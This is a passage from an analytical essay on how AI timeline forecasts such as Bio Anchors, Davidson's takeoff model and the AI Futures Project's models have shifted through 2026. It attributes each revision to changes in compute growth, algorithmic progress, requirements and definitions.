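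He then allowed for growth to slow as training runs became too expensive. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario, in 2026 in the aggressive one and in 2035 in the conservative one, with a mean of 2030. In reply to a reader, Crox agreed that the necessary data centres would very likely cost more than he had assumed. He thought this might affect his predictions only to a limited extent, because a single training run may take a small share of a company's computing budget. For example, GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024.

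His calculation also switches targets, because it uses an estimate of how much AI R&D the models could automate to find the compute required to automate the whole economy. Davidson expected AI to automate R&D about twice as fast as the rest of the economy, so 2.5% of AI R&D might correspond to only about 1% of all cognitive tasks. According to Crox, starting from 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement to about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which delays the date by less than half a year if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The error would be larger if the hardest jobs need much more compute than Davidson thought, as AI's uneven abilities suggest.

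Alexander's retrospective uses Crox's work but gives slightly different growth rates. It compares an assumed 3.6-fold growth in effective compute with an observed 10.7-fold growth, which combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence. Crox's and Alexander's assumed rates probably describe different parts of the same projection. In Davidson's simple calculation without automation, growth starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year (fivefold) and falls to 0.4 (2.5-fold) once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. An average of 3.6-fold lies between those rates. The observed rates differ because Crox and Alexander used slightly different estimates for physical compute.

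To convert a growth rate into OOMs a year, one takes its base-10 logarithm:

| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Years to gain four OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 10 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 3.9 |
| 12-fold | 1.08 | 3.7 |

The difference between 10.7 and 12 hardly matters, but the difference between what forecasters assumed and what happened matters a great deal. The next table starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and keeps growth constant, leaving out any help from AI. It shows when the largest training run would reach different requirements:

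| Effective FLOP required | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁹ | 2048 | 2035 |
| 10³⁶ | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10³³ | 2037 | 2029 |
| 2 × 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |

At 10³⁶ FLOP, faster growth alone brings the date forward by ten years, as much as Cotra's 2022 revision did. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP brings the date forward by five years when growth is slow but only three when it is fast. A lower threshold that reduces the compute requirement by a given factor therefore shortens the forecast by fewer years than Cotra would have expected in 2022.

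Astral Codex Ten traces the main error in Bio Anchors, its low estimate of algorithmic progress, to the evidence behind it. Cotra's main source had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate to roughly 1.3-fold, partly because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but have no such benchmark for a transformative model. The observed rate was threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, and the rest came from the evidence she used. Later research found that estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether the task is easy or hard, and that the image-recognition task was an easy one.

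Crox got a date of late 2034 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, and got 2030 only after also lowering the requirement. Alexander overstates the effect of the growth rates when he attributes the 2030 date to them. Neither change depends on forecasting a different event. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) likewise reports that updating the FTM for faster progress in compute and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

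Bio Anchors had given a less than 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026. Alexander cites the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Ranges would have given the early dates more probability, and a formal test of the model might have shown how much its results depended on algorithms.

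### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that correcting the inputs could not make this kind of forecast reliable. In Alexander's account, he distrusted the biological anchors and expected AGI to come from a change of approach that could not be expressed as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920, but in 1900 they could not have built one even with many more of the engines they had. If AI is like this, effective compute doesn't measure the distance to AGI, and dividing a shift in forecast dates into orders of magnitude explains only the model.

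Alexander replies that no such change had occurred by 2026. He sees only two breaks in the trends: training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when models started using much more computation while answering. The earlier break was already in Cotra's data. He doesn't think the later one was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and he doubts that it was large enough to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude.

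He also credits Yudkowsky with a better argument for early dates. Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, so a date in the 2050s was too late either way. Deep learning did succeed quickly, and the argument correctly implied an earlier date without any estimate of compute.

The reply is convincing about the trends but less so about effective compute as a measure. Since 2024, much of the improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and models with almost the same pretraining loss have had clearly different abilities. Forecasters can convert these gains into effective compute afterwards, but that doesn't show they could have predicted the gains. The estimates of how much each revision changed the forecasts are therefore more reliable about why the forecasts moved than about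 what is driving AI progress.

### Two dates from the same forecaster

By 2026, several forecasters had given separate dates for automated AI research, or a step towards it, and for something closer to the 2020 target. These pairs of dates don't depend on a 2020 compute requirement. Two of the pairs use Cotra's notion of parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow work in a field more than losing the people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies it to AI R&D and to a wider group of activities, including the whole AI supply chain and winning wars. The AI Futures Project gives dates for the Automated Coder (AC) and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

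| Forecaster | Median for the earlier event | Median for the later event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI R&D parity, early 2031 | Parity in the AI supply chain and war, late 2034 | about 3.5 years |
| Cotra | AI research parity, early 2030 | AI production parity, mid-2032 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland | AC, early 2032 | TED-AI, January 2035 | about 3 years |
| Kokotajlo | AC, late 2029 | TED-AI, December 2030 | about 1 year |

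Eli Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's dates are from around January 2026, and Cotra's are those Greenblatt reports. The later events all differ somewhat from the "virtual human" of 2020, which only had to match ordinary remote workers. TED-AI requires more skill, and production parity also requires robots. The differences in the table are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the effect of the new target. Even so, the largest is less than a fifth of the twenty years between Cotra's 2020 median and the typical forecasts of 2026.

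Subtracting one median from another also exaggerates how long the second step is likely to take. Suppose automating AI research has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the next step independently has the same odds. The median for each step is one year, but the chance that both take one year is 36%, so the median for completing both is 11 years. The median dates for completing the first step and completing both are therefore ten years apart, although the second step will probably take one year.

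Greenblatt's median for TED-AI is about three and a half years after his median for AI R&D parity. But if AI R&D parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow about 1.75 years later. The gap is shorter in that case partly because he thinks an early start and a fast takeoff tend to go together.

His medians for TED-AI and for parity in the supply chain and war are close together, but he doesn't expect the two to arrive at the same time. Their order depends on how much feedback speeds up progress. In a reply on the Redwood Research post, he explained that TED-AI would probably come first if progress is fast, because AI would improve before anyone could build enough robots. If progress is slow, factories and armies could fill up with robots before AI matches the best human experts.

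The gap between the AC and TED-AI dates also depends partly on judgement. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland's date for an AC is about a year and a half later than his model's date, and his date for TED-AI is about a year and a half earlier. He moved the TED-AI date earlier because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Without the two adjustments, the gap would be about six years instead of three.

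Small differences between definitions of automated AI research affect forecasts less. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028, and a 26% chance of a stricter milestone at which dismissing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. He had earlier given full automation about a 15% chance by then. New evidence, mainly AI's success at very large software projects, therefore raised his estimate by about 11 percentage points, while the weaker definition added four.

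Cotra's forecasts show something similar over a longer period. In 2022, her median for AI that automates most AI research was about 2040. By 2026, her median for AI research parity was early 2030. The definitions differ slightly, but both describe AI that contributes more to AI research than people do, or close to it. Her forecast moved another ten years earlier with little change of target. In March 2026, in light of new evidence, she judged her January predictions about software engineering much too conservative.

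These comparisons are weak because the short gap between the two dates depends on the forecasters' expectation that automated research will greatly speed up progress. If ten years of work remained, someone who accepted the new target but expected only a 1.3-fold speed-up would put AI scientists almost eight years after automated AI research. Changing the target would then move that person's published date far more.

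### Revisions since 2025

The AI Futures Project has forecast the same few milestones repeatedly since April 2025, so its revisions show how much dates can move when the target stays fixed. In December 2025, its new model gave a much later date for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an AC. With median inputs, the old model had given January 2027, or September 2028 if time horizons grew only exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference from the earlier date as follows:

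| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and the number of researchers | 1 year |
| Limits on experiment compute | 1 year |

The largest change had two causes. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and it treated AI as very helpful well before it could automate coding. A bug caused about half of the second error. The limit on experiment compute also weakens the feedback. Together, these changes account for about three of the five years. That is half the six years Davidson attributed to AI speeding up progress, and it moved the date in the opposite direction.

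The forecasters themselves moved less than their model. Lifland had never fully trusted the old one and had put the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model did. The following medians for AGI, by which they now mean TED-AI, come from the history he published in January 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
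| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The largest drop in the table, Kokotajlo's 20 years during 2020, compares answers to two different questions. The 2050 date is a rough inference from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 date is the year by which he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would have passed, which could happen before AGI exists. The record doesn't show how much of the drop was a change of mind.

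Lifland attributes the long decline in his own median forecast mostly to evidence, such as unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics and exam benchmarks, the release of GPT-4, and high scores on tests of AI research. But he also thinks one revision in 2024 came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner, the kind of influence Cotra had worried about.

Several newspapers reporting on the new model also misleadingly compared a new median with 2027, the most likely single year in the older forecast. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its most likely year, so this comparison shows an apparent delay even if the forecaster has not changed their mind.

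In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their TED-AI dates about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. The main reasons were new measurements of time horizons and the rapid spread of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

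Two of Kokotajlo's changes explain most of his shift. He cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, which shortens the remaining wait by 27%, or about a year. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need, which removes about another six months. He did not change the definition of an AC. As in Crox's rerun of the FTM, the date moved because progress was faster and the requirement seemed lower.

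The August update made the dates slightly earlier and clarified what they meant. The AI Futures Project had not been consistent about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From then on, it assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, which gives earlier dates than allowing for new laws or a voluntary pause. Greenblatt's dates account for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI down, and he wasn't sure that this was the right choice. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may therefore give dates a year apart because they make different political assumptions.

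In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made a larger revision. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now they all expected one during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They changed their minds because METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Their *AI 2027* scenario had placed that speedup five months later.

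The revision depends on one uncertain measurement. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same across METR's plausible range, the speed-up due to AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.4. AI would be a useful assistant at 1.2, with feedback still weak, while at 2.4 it would already be speeding up research more than Davidson expected it to once it could do a fifth of all cognitive work. The group lengthened its forecasts in 2025 mainly because it lowered its estimate of this speed-up, and shortened them in November 2026 because METR's estimate was higher than it had expected.
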